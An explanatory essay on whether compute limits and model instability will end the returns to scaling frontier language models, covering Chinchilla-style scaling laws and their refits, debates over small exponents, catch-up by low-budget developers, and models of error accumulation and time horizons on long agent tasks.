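# Will limits on compute and growing model instability end the returns to scaling frontier AI?

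## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Scaling means making an AI model more capable by giving it more computation, parameters and data. Since about 2020 it has driven much of the progress in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People disagree about how long scaling can keep improving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some expect extra computation to bring too little improvement. Others expect power, chips or money to run short, and others argue that larger models on longer tasks stray further from what their users asked for. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

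### How a model learns and what that costs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, the model processes a very large amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (usually billions of numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) describes the finished model as an approximation of the distribution of its training data.

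Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 18% would have a loss of about 1.7. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what follows "She opened the". This unpredictability sets a minimum loss, and a better model can reduce only the part above that minimum, called the reducible loss.

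Researchers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

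All of this describes pretraining, the stage that the classic scaling laws cover. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's own attempts at tasks and makes the better ones more likely. They also let the finished model use more inference compute, the computation it does while working on a task. "More scale" can therefore mean more pretraining, more RL or more inference compute.

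### Scaling laws, from Kaplan to Chinchilla

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It is usually a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute (or parameters, or data) raised to a small negative power. The size of that power is called the scaling exponent. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as each resource grew, provided the other two were not in short supply. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

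A laboratory could train small models, extend the line, and estimate how good a large model would be before paying for it. The AI researcher Sam Bowman called this "a powerful tool for driving investment" (quoted in Willison, 2023), since a team could propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence in the result.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, but their recommendation did not last. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The field followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and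 concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how parameter updates shrink during training. The earlier team had used one schedule length for every run, which made short training look less effective than it is.

To test their result they built Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, over four times its data and the same compute. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Their formula for the loss has become standard:

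L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text. The middle term is the added loss from a finite model, and the last term is the added loss from finite training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* states that it had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questions the published fit of this formula.

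The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now train smaller models on far more data because small models are cheaper to run for millions of users. A released model's departure from the ratio can therefore be deliberate, which matters when checking whether the model has fallen short of a scaling law.

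### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (November 2024), the economist Scott Sumner thought that a person who absorbed a hundred good textbooks instead of ten would probably not know even twice as much economics. He suspected that language models also get diminishing returns from more data, and cited a Bloomberg report that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had not performed as well as the company hoped.

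Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, replied in the comments that this was true and that everyone in the field should already have known it: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." The power laws that developers used to plan their models included diminishing returns. A result worse than those laws predict would be news, and Gwern takes this to be the real meaning of "diminishing returns" in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*.

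Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 3.00, and each doubling of parameters cuts the loss by 5%. The loss is then 2.85 at 2 billion parameters, 2.71 at 4 billion and 2.57 at 8 billion. The first extra billion parameters reduced the loss by 0.15, while the last four billion reduced it by only 0.14. Returns are diminishing in the ordinary sense, but the loss still follows the law. The law would have failed if the 8-billion model had a loss of 2.65.

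The ordinary sense matters because returns can follow a law exactly and still be too small to justify the expense. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calls the laws "a proof of poor but predictable scaling". Showing that a model has fallen below the law is harder than the example suggests, because there is no single law. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys how researchers fit these formulas and warns that the choice of equation, training set-up or optimisation method can change the result.

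Saturation of returns means that more compute adds little measured performance. A supply limit means that compute itself stops growing at its past rate, which *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an older estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, put at four to five times a year. Under a supply limit, more compute may still improve performance as before, but nobody can power or pay for it. The two can look the same from outside. Gwern raised this possibility about the disappointing models of 2024, noting that modest gains were to be expected if they had only ten times GPT-4's compute rather than a hundred times.

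Data doesn't fit clearly into either category. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns shrink if the model grows while the dataset stays fixed, so a shortage of text would look like saturation on a chart of performance against compute.

### Loss, benchmarks and usefulness

Gwern's reply also listed ways the new models might have fallen short. They might have failed during training, or trained normally without predicting text any better. They might have predicted text as well as hoped but stagnated on benchmarks, or done well on benchmarks without impressing users. Each possibility has different causes, and telling them apart takes more than one measure.

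Loss is the smoothest of these measures and the furthest from what users care about. It averages over every token, so a comma counts as much as the digit that makes a calculation right. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on real language tasks, and noted that a smooth decline in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Scores tend to improve as loss falls, though unevenly. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, for example, but did worse on four. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they may level off only because models already answer nearly every question correctly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) compared benchmarks on which the leading models had similar scores. The best mathematics scores were nearly perfect, but scores on most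 writing benchmarks had stalled well below the maximum. Only the writing results hint at a limit in the models or in the task.

Usefulness means whether a model gets work done at a worthwhile cost, including the cost of its mistakes and supervision. Forethought argues that financial returns could grow quickly even while technical measures of quality improve slowly. Technical measures can also improve faster than financial returns, for example if a model passes exams but can't be left to work on a project unsupervised.

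The time horizon is meant to make benchmarks better reflect usefulness. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The same model's 80% horizon will be shorter, because it succeeds more often on shorter tasks. Neither figure measures how long the model itself runs.

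### Internal drift and how it could limit returns

"Internal drift" has no standard definition. It generally means that a model departs from its initial course, which can happen in three settings.

- **During a training run**, the loss can jump or stop falling, so that engineers have to restart the run or abandon it. This is what Gwern meant by models that "explode during training".
- **During a long task**, a model can begin well and then lose the goal or build on an early mistake. It generates text one token at a time and conditions each token on what it has already written, so a false statement on page one can become a premise on page three.
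- **Over successive rounds of training**, small changes in behaviour can accumulate. That might happen when developers train a model on text that earlier models wrote, or when repeated RL rewards something slightly different from what they wanted.

Evidence about one setting doesn't carry over to another. For example, a training run with a smooth loss curve can still produce a model that strays from a day-long task. The literature also uses the word in other ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is about the perceived fidelity of responses, which is none of the three.

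Even if drift is real and grows with scale, it does not necessarily reduce the returns to scaling. The most direct way it could do so is by making models fail at long tasks. If the valuable work takes days and a model reliably drifts off task after hours, better performance in the first hour adds little value.

Drift can also raise the cost of work without stopping it. Suppose an attempt at a task costs $10 in inference compute, an expert charges $40 to check it, and each failure means starting from scratch. With an 80% success rate, each accepted result costs $62.50 on average. At 50% it costs $100, and halving the inference cost only lowers that to $90. A benchmark that scores single attempts would measure the drop in success rate but not the cost of checking.

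Developers may also withhold a model or pause its training because they don't trust its behaviour. Capability then keeps rising inside the laboratory, but customers don't benefit from it. This decision depends on how much risk the developers will accept, and they could make it well before drift made the model unprofitable to use.

### The main positions

The full pessimistic thesis is that limits on compute and growing model instability will together end the returns to scaling. Searches found no single work that argues all of it, so it is best treated as a composite of works that each argue a part. Majumdar comes closest. He derives a ceiling on reliability that no model of any size can pass, because the prompt leaves part of the right answer undetermined, and he adds that errors build up as a model generates text. But the task sets this ceiling, and extra context from search or other tools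 can raise it. His argument doesn't depend on larger models drifting more or on chips running short.

**Returns are running out.** Sumner says that feeding models more data already brings "pretty severe diminishing returns", so very general intelligence may arrive more slowly than enthusiasts expect. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and how disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm them, but argues that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over.

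**Inputs will run out**, or at least arrive more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will prefer to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns at each step, instead of betting on a thousandfold jump. The time between planning a model and deploying it is also getting longer, so each step takes longer to complete. Epoch AI therefore predicts slower growth in compute, but doesn't claim that adding compute will stop improving models.

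**Instability will cancel the gains.** Chakrabarti (2026) writes that "bigger language models are less reliable" in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models in his tests began their answers more accurately, then deteriorated faster as the answer went on. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also holds that larger models perform better but "fail more confidently". Chakrabarti's claim is broader than his figures support, because he measures deterioration relative to where each model started. On one test of long factual answers, 63% of the claims were unsupported at the start for the smallest model in the Qwen3 family, compared with 11% for the largest. Applying his rates of deterioration gives about 72% and 28% by the end, so the larger model deteriorated faster but still made far fewer unsupported claims.

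**Scaling continues without a matching rise in stability problems.** Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in December 2024 that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than earlier ones had. But in the passage Willison (2024) quoted, he maintained that "scaling is continuing", and had perhaps sped up, if one counts the compute used after training as well as during it. He didn't mention stability, so the claim that stability problems stay small needs separate evidence.

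## Theory: how much each increase in compute should buy

The usual starting point for estimating what extra compute buys is the Chinchilla formula. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, it is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the floor, and the other two terms are the losses from a finite model and from finite training.

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms come to 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. About 87% of its loss therefore cannot be reduced, and more compute can lower only the remaining 13%.

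### From the formula to a price in compute

Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller. The parameter term then falls by about 0.34% of its value and the data term rises by about 0.28% of its value. The best split is the one where these changes cancel. Writing α for the parameter exponent and β for the data exponent, that means

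α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)), with tokens growing as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula makes both terms shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the compute exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, which is a reduction of about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)). If frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, as Epoch AI estimated, a 90-fold increase takes about three years.

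These figures depend heavily on the constants. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, researchers at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. Their results differed partly because the original team had rounded its data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The original team's fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as that team confirmed. The published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla.

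The refitted compute exponent is about 0.178. Ten times the compute therefore removes 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. Moving both refitted exponents up or down by one standard error (0.02) changes the 49 to between 40 and 62. A small correction to the exponents can thus change the compute needed by a factor of two.

Returns diminish under either set of constants. With the refit constants, the first tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level lowers the loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023.

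### The case that the price is too high

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that these exponents are too small for scaling to be sustainable. They write the scaling law as L = A/N^α, with no floor on the loss L, where N can stand for parameters, data or compute, and they put α at 0.05 to 0.10 for language models. Halving the loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources if α is 0.10, and about a million times if it is 0.05. Coveney and Succi (2025) had already made this calculation in *The wall confronting large language models*, where they argued that scaling laws severely limit how far these models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions.

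They don't claim that progress has stopped, and they accept that scaling hasn't hit a "wall", which they define as loss rising as data grows. They argue that scaling is inefficient compared with numerical methods in physics, where N might be the number of points on a grid. A typical grid method has an exponent of 2, so halving its error takes only 1.4 times as many points. Methods based on random sampling have an exponent of about 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many samples, which specialists already consider poor.

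The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar case in *The Scaling Paradox*, using charts from Kaplan and colleagues. One chart shows that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable when the compute it requires grows much faster than the third power. Better algorithms reduce the compute required, by about threefold a year in the estimate he uses, but Ord thinks they don't change the exponent.

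Succi and his fellow physicists call further scaling "a sure recipe for energy burnout" and recommend models that build in knowledge of the physical world. Ord, by contrast, thinks the developers' enthusiasm made sense, because they could still spend thousands of times more than anyone had spent on a machine-learning experiment, and a system that could do much of the world's work might be worth even that much.

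### What a floor does to the measured exponent

Both arguments rest on total loss, which includes a floor that scaling cannot reduce. As a model approaches that floor, its total loss barely falls, even if it is still learning well. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla has a floor of 1.817 and a reducible loss of 0.157, for a total of 1.974. Ten times the compute would remove a third of the reducible loss but lower the total by less than 3%.

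The exponent of total loss measured at that point would be about 0.014, far below even the range that Succi and colleagues use. No amount of compute could halve the loss from there, because half of 1.974 is below the floor. With this exponent, their doubling rule would wrongly give 2^71 times the compute, because the rule only works for a loss that can fall to zero.

Ord also points out that Chinchilla's loss curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, which he takes as a sign of even worse scaling. But a floor on the loss would produce such a bend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, shows that a power law with a floor is straight on those axes only after the floor is subtracted.

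The objection Succi and colleagues heard most often was that loss is not like the error of a numerical method, because developers aren't trying to reach zero and usually stop training earlier so that the model doesn't memorise its training text and do worse on new text. They reply that a sound numerical method should approach the right answer as N grows, and that a field which drops this requirement gives up some reliability. They also argue that efficiency is poor even without this requirement.

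This second answer is their "pedestal" argument, the pedestal being their word for the floor. Another group had argued that published exponents look too small because the fits ignore it, and that the true exponent is nearer 1/3. Succi and colleagues rescale the loss so that it starts at 1:

L = p + (1 − p)/N^α

Here p is the pedestal. They then calculate a "running exponent", the percentage fall in total loss for each 1% increase in N. With α = 1/3, the removable part of the loss exceeds the pedestal only while N is below ((1 − p)/p)³, which is 729 for p = 0.1 and about a million for p = 0.01. Language models train on far more data than that, so the authors conclude that the exponent of 1/3 is irrelevant to large models.

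The algebra is right, and on the Chinchilla constants, too, the data term drops below the floor after a few hundred million tokens, a tiny dataset by current standards. But the conclusion about efficiency doesn't follow, because a low running exponent can simply mean that little is left to learn. With p = 0.1 and N = 1 million, the running exponent is only about 0.03, but the removable part of the loss has fallen from 0.9 to 0.009. The model has therefore learned 99% of what there was to learn, and eight times more data would still halve the rest.

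A better version of their worry is that the fitted floor may not be the true one. It was extrapolated from a few hundred training runs, and the estimate rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when Epoch AI refitted the same experiments. It could include errors that this kind of model can't remove but another kind could. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a temporary bottleneck in data or optimisation, a persistent error in the model and a real floor can all look alike over a short range of compute. It suggests ways to tell them apart. If longer training restores the old slope, the cause was a temporary bottleneck. If a differently structured model does better on the same data, some of the apparent floor was due to the old model. If several well-chosen designs converge on the same loss over a long range of compute, a real floor becomes more plausible.

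### Which loss matters for usefulness

Reducible loss is a better guide than total loss to how much more compute can improve a model, because it leaves out what no model could learn. It is still a poor guide to usefulness, because some abilities help predict very few tokens. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of elementary arithmetic, whose rules a model has to learn to predict a small set of tokens.

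Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. Users would notice the change at once. The model's loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0022, which for a model like Chinchilla is about 0.1% of the total loss and 1.4% of the reducible loss.

So neither 1,024 nor 90 is the factor by which compute must grow to make a model twice as useful. Whether poor returns are still worthwhile depends partly on whether some valuable tasks become possible only above a certain level of compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum reply, suggests that for inference compute, buyers might accept very steep costs if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem and a $100 query couldn't. The writer isn't sure whether such thresholds exist.

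### Where the exponents come from

Researchers have not agreed on why loss follows a power law or why the exponents have the values they do. An explanation would help them judge whether they could improve the exponents. One family of theories traces the exponents to patterns in the data, and another to the way models learn.

Succi and colleagues rely on a geometrical theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. In this theory, the intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe most of the variation in the data. Sharma and Kaplan treat a model with N parameters as dividing the space into N small cells, each with sides of length N^(−1/d). If the model fits a straight line (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) within each cell, its error grows as the square of the side, and its squared error as the fourth power. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d). Doubling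 N halves the loss in four dimensions, but in 40 dimensions, where the loss falls as N^(−0.1), halving it takes 1,024 times as many parameters.

Succi and colleagues conclude from this that any dataset with more than 40 intrinsic dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. They estimate about 100 dimensions for language models, which would give an exponent of 0.04, and they expect still lower values for data that vary roughly instead of smoothly, such as the velocity of a turbulent fluid. But they introduce 4/d as a lower bound, so the actual exponent could be much higher than 0.04. The theory also describes an error that vanishes as N grows, which corresponds to reducible loss. For reducible loss, Hoffmann and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.34, which would imply about 12 dimensions, not 100, if 4/d were exact.

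In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from measurements of text. Their theory applies when only data is in short supply, and it has two steps.

Nearby tokens are more strongly correlated than distant ones. In a finite sample, random noise hides the weaker correlations, and this noise shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. More data therefore lets a model use tokens further back. In TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation between tokens falls as distance to the power −0.88, so doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much data.

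The other step is that a longer context makes the next token easier to predict. In TinyStories, the uncertainty about the next token, minus its limiting value, falls as context length to the power −0.325. Combining the two steps gives a data exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. The same calculation gives 0.141 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch and found loss curves with slopes close to these predictions. The predictions had no free parameters, which makes the match impressive. Halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times the data for the stories and 136 times for Wikipedia. However, the models in these tests used only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models can take in more than 100,000. The authors say they don't know whether the result carries over, and they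 leave open the possibility that an undiscovered architecture would have a better exponent on the same text.

Word frequencies could play a similar role when model size is the constraint. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. A few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. In the toy model, this pattern and a limit on width are enough to produce a power law, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two text datasets.

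Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take the opposite view. Gore and Liu belonged to the group whose floor argument Succi and colleagues tried to answer. They think that three general features of language models fix the exponents, almost regardless of the data:

- **Training time.** A function called softmax turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. As the model grows confident, the signal that tells it how to adjust its parameters fades, and loss falls as training time to the power −1/3.
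- **Width.** A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so they interfere with one another. The resulting error is proportional to one divided by the width.
- **Depth.** Most layers make similar small corrections, and averaging over more of them gives an error proportional to one divided by the number of layers.

The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. If a model keeps the same shape as it grows, parameters grow as the cube of width, so the parameter exponent is also 1/3. With both exponents at 1/3, the formula from the Chinchilla derivation gives a compute exponent of 1/6. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute, which is between the 49 times implied by the refit and the 90 times implied by the published constants.

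Liu and Gore checked this against three families of models. For four models from Pythia, an open suite, they fitted the training-time exponent to the data and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Data from Chinchilla and another family, Farseer, also fit well, although for their main results they fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. They present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more work. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) supports the exponent but changes part of the explanation. Its experiments on real language models found the predicted growth of internal scores in some attention heads, which select which earlier tokens to use, but not in the final layer, which outputs the next token.

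The two views might both be right, but for different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower exponents derived by Cagnetta and colleagues apply early in training, when a model still spreads its probabilities widely, and that the exponent becomes 1/3 once the model is confident. If so, small experiments would underestimate what large training runs gain from more data.

If the exponents are fixed, developers can make progress by lowering the coefficients, the numbers that multiply each term. With a compute exponent of 1/6, cutting the overall coefficient by 10% has the same effect as multiplying compute by (1/0.9)^6, or nearly 1.9. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a newer method for adjusting parameters during training, which appears to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much. They also argue that the number of training steps matters more than the amount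 of unique text. If they are right, developers could keep reducing loss by reusing good data, and a shortage of new text would limit progress less than the Chinchilla formula implies.

These theories neither give a scale at which the power law must break down nor guarantee that it will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the slope as a local, empirical fit that can differ between regimes. *Coupled Scaling* conjectures that progress comes more in steps, in which a structural change to the models makes new things learnable and the models then learn them as they scale, but its evidence doesn't yet establish that pattern.

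### Why low-budget models could catch up

Diminishing returns also affect the gap between developers. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT compare a frontier developer whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training. They model both with the same Chinchilla-style law, L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Cheaper hardware gives each developer 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go 2.8 times further. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year without any extra spending. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. If the two developers start out equal, the formula gives the following results.

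| Years since equal start | Frontier spending | Meek model's reducible loss | Frontier model's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The frontier developer's lead peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though it is spending hundreds of thousands of times more by the end. The lead shrinks because by then the frontier developer has made most of the available improvement, while the meek developer still has much of it left to make. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also modeled frontier spending that stops growing after five years, and the gap changed little.

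If hardware and algorithms keep improving at the same past rates, a developer with a fixed budget would get 1,024 times more effective compute, the physicists' figure, in about five years. A large increase in compute therefore need not require an equally large increase in spending.

People who only want to run models may catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. A user who can afford to run a model ten times larger gets one that took about a hundred times more compute to train, because training data grows with model size. Their benchmark evidence is mixed. The gap closes when they group models by price, but it does not clearly close when they group them by size.

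How well this applies to real developers depends on whether they have access to the same algorithms and learn from the same distribution of data. A laboratory that keeps its best methods secret would hold its lead for longer. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure about their conclusions when developers use RL or synthetic data, since a model can then learn things that human text doesn't contain. This is a serious gap because frontier developers now rely on RL.

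Whether the gap shrinks also depends on how it is measured. The table shows the difference between the two models' losses, which shrinks over time, but the ratio of their reducible losses grows. The meek model has 1.2 times as much reducible loss as the frontier model after one year and about seven times as much after ten. The ratio might be the better measure if success depends on avoiding rare mistakes or beating an opponent. Gundlach and colleagues accept that in competitive settings a small difference in loss could lead to a large difference in results. They also find that the frontier model's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

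Their own test of whether anyone could tell two models apart supports the same conclusion. They calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to identify the better predictor with 95% confidence. By their formula, the observer needs about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 30 after ten years, which is still only a sentence or two. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) interprets the paper as showing that users will find it increasingly hard to see a difference. That may be true of ordinary users, who are much slower to tell models apart than an ideal observer, but it is less likely on work that runs to thousands of tokens.

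If the argument holds, scaling keeps improving the best models, but the reward for having the best one shrinks. A frontier developer would have to earn back the cost of each training run before cheaper models became good enough to take its customers. Investors could then stop funding larger runs well before the scaling law stopped holding.

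## Theory: why errors might accumulate or be corrected

Loss measures a model's average error per token, but one bad step in a long task can ruin all the work that follows. In the simplest case, a task has n steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed 50% of the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
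|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 steps | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 223 steps | 693 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps | 90% |

Both sides of the scaling debate can use this formula. A model that gets 99% of its steps right will almost never finish a task of 1,000 steps. But raising its per-step accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets it complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. For small error rates, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles that length.

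That doesn't make up for poor returns to compute, though. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, halving them would take 49 to 90 times the compute and only double the length of feasible tasks. Even with the 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the length of feasible tasks would grow only about 1.5-fold each year.

Actual growth has been faster. The research organisation METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the 50% time horizon was doubling about every seven months, or more than tripling each year. If the chain model is roughly right, the errors that ruin tasks have fallen much faster than average loss. This is plausible because average loss gives little weight to the few tokens that a task may depend on, and because RL rewards success at the task itself.

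### What the chain leaves out

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, that they are equally hard and that a model never recovers from a mistake.

Recovering from mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose an agent (a model that acts on its own, for example by running code) gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm. Then only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

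Mistakes may also cluster in some runs. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half of its runs and 98.1% in the other half. The average is still 99%, but because the mistakes are concentrated in the less accurate runs, the agent completes a 100-step task 53% of the time, compared with 37% under the formula.

A different kind of dependence hurts the agent, because one mistake can make the next more likely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* attributes this to exposure bias. In pretraining, a model only continues text others wrote, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own errors. The paper concludes that models have no mechanism for detecting or correcting errors that build up this way.

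That claim is too strong for current models, since RL does train them on their own attempts. METR's researchers also compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with runs by a later model, and found the later model much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it.

### Ord's half-life model

The best-known version of the chain model comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He measured the length of a task in minutes of human working time and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, provided it has got that far. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It gives the success rate

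S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls h a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. In the chain version, the 80% length is ln(0.8)/ln(p) and the 50% length is ln(0.5)/ln(p). Dividing one by the other removes p:

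80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322

Every agent's 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon, however capable it is. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes, a 90% horizon of 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does. The 99% horizon lags the 50% horizon by about four years, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds two more years.

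Ord found that his curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. His curve predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.322 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the ratio was 0.25, which he thought was close enough given the noise. But METR reported 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of 50% horizons, so the prediction looks somewhat too high.

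He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. He limited this interpretation to METR's tasks, which computers could score automatically and which involved no other agents.

### Do failures become rarer as a task goes on?

The half-life model didn't fit people well. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing mistakes, but he noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern. He added in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could also produce it in the agents' curves.

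Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. An agent's average success rate on one-hour tasks is then 50%. If every task had a 50% chance of success per hour, the average would be 25% on two-hour tasks and 6% on four-hour tasks. With the mixture, it is 41% and 33%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from easy tasks. The hourly failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. The mixture also gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is within METR's range.

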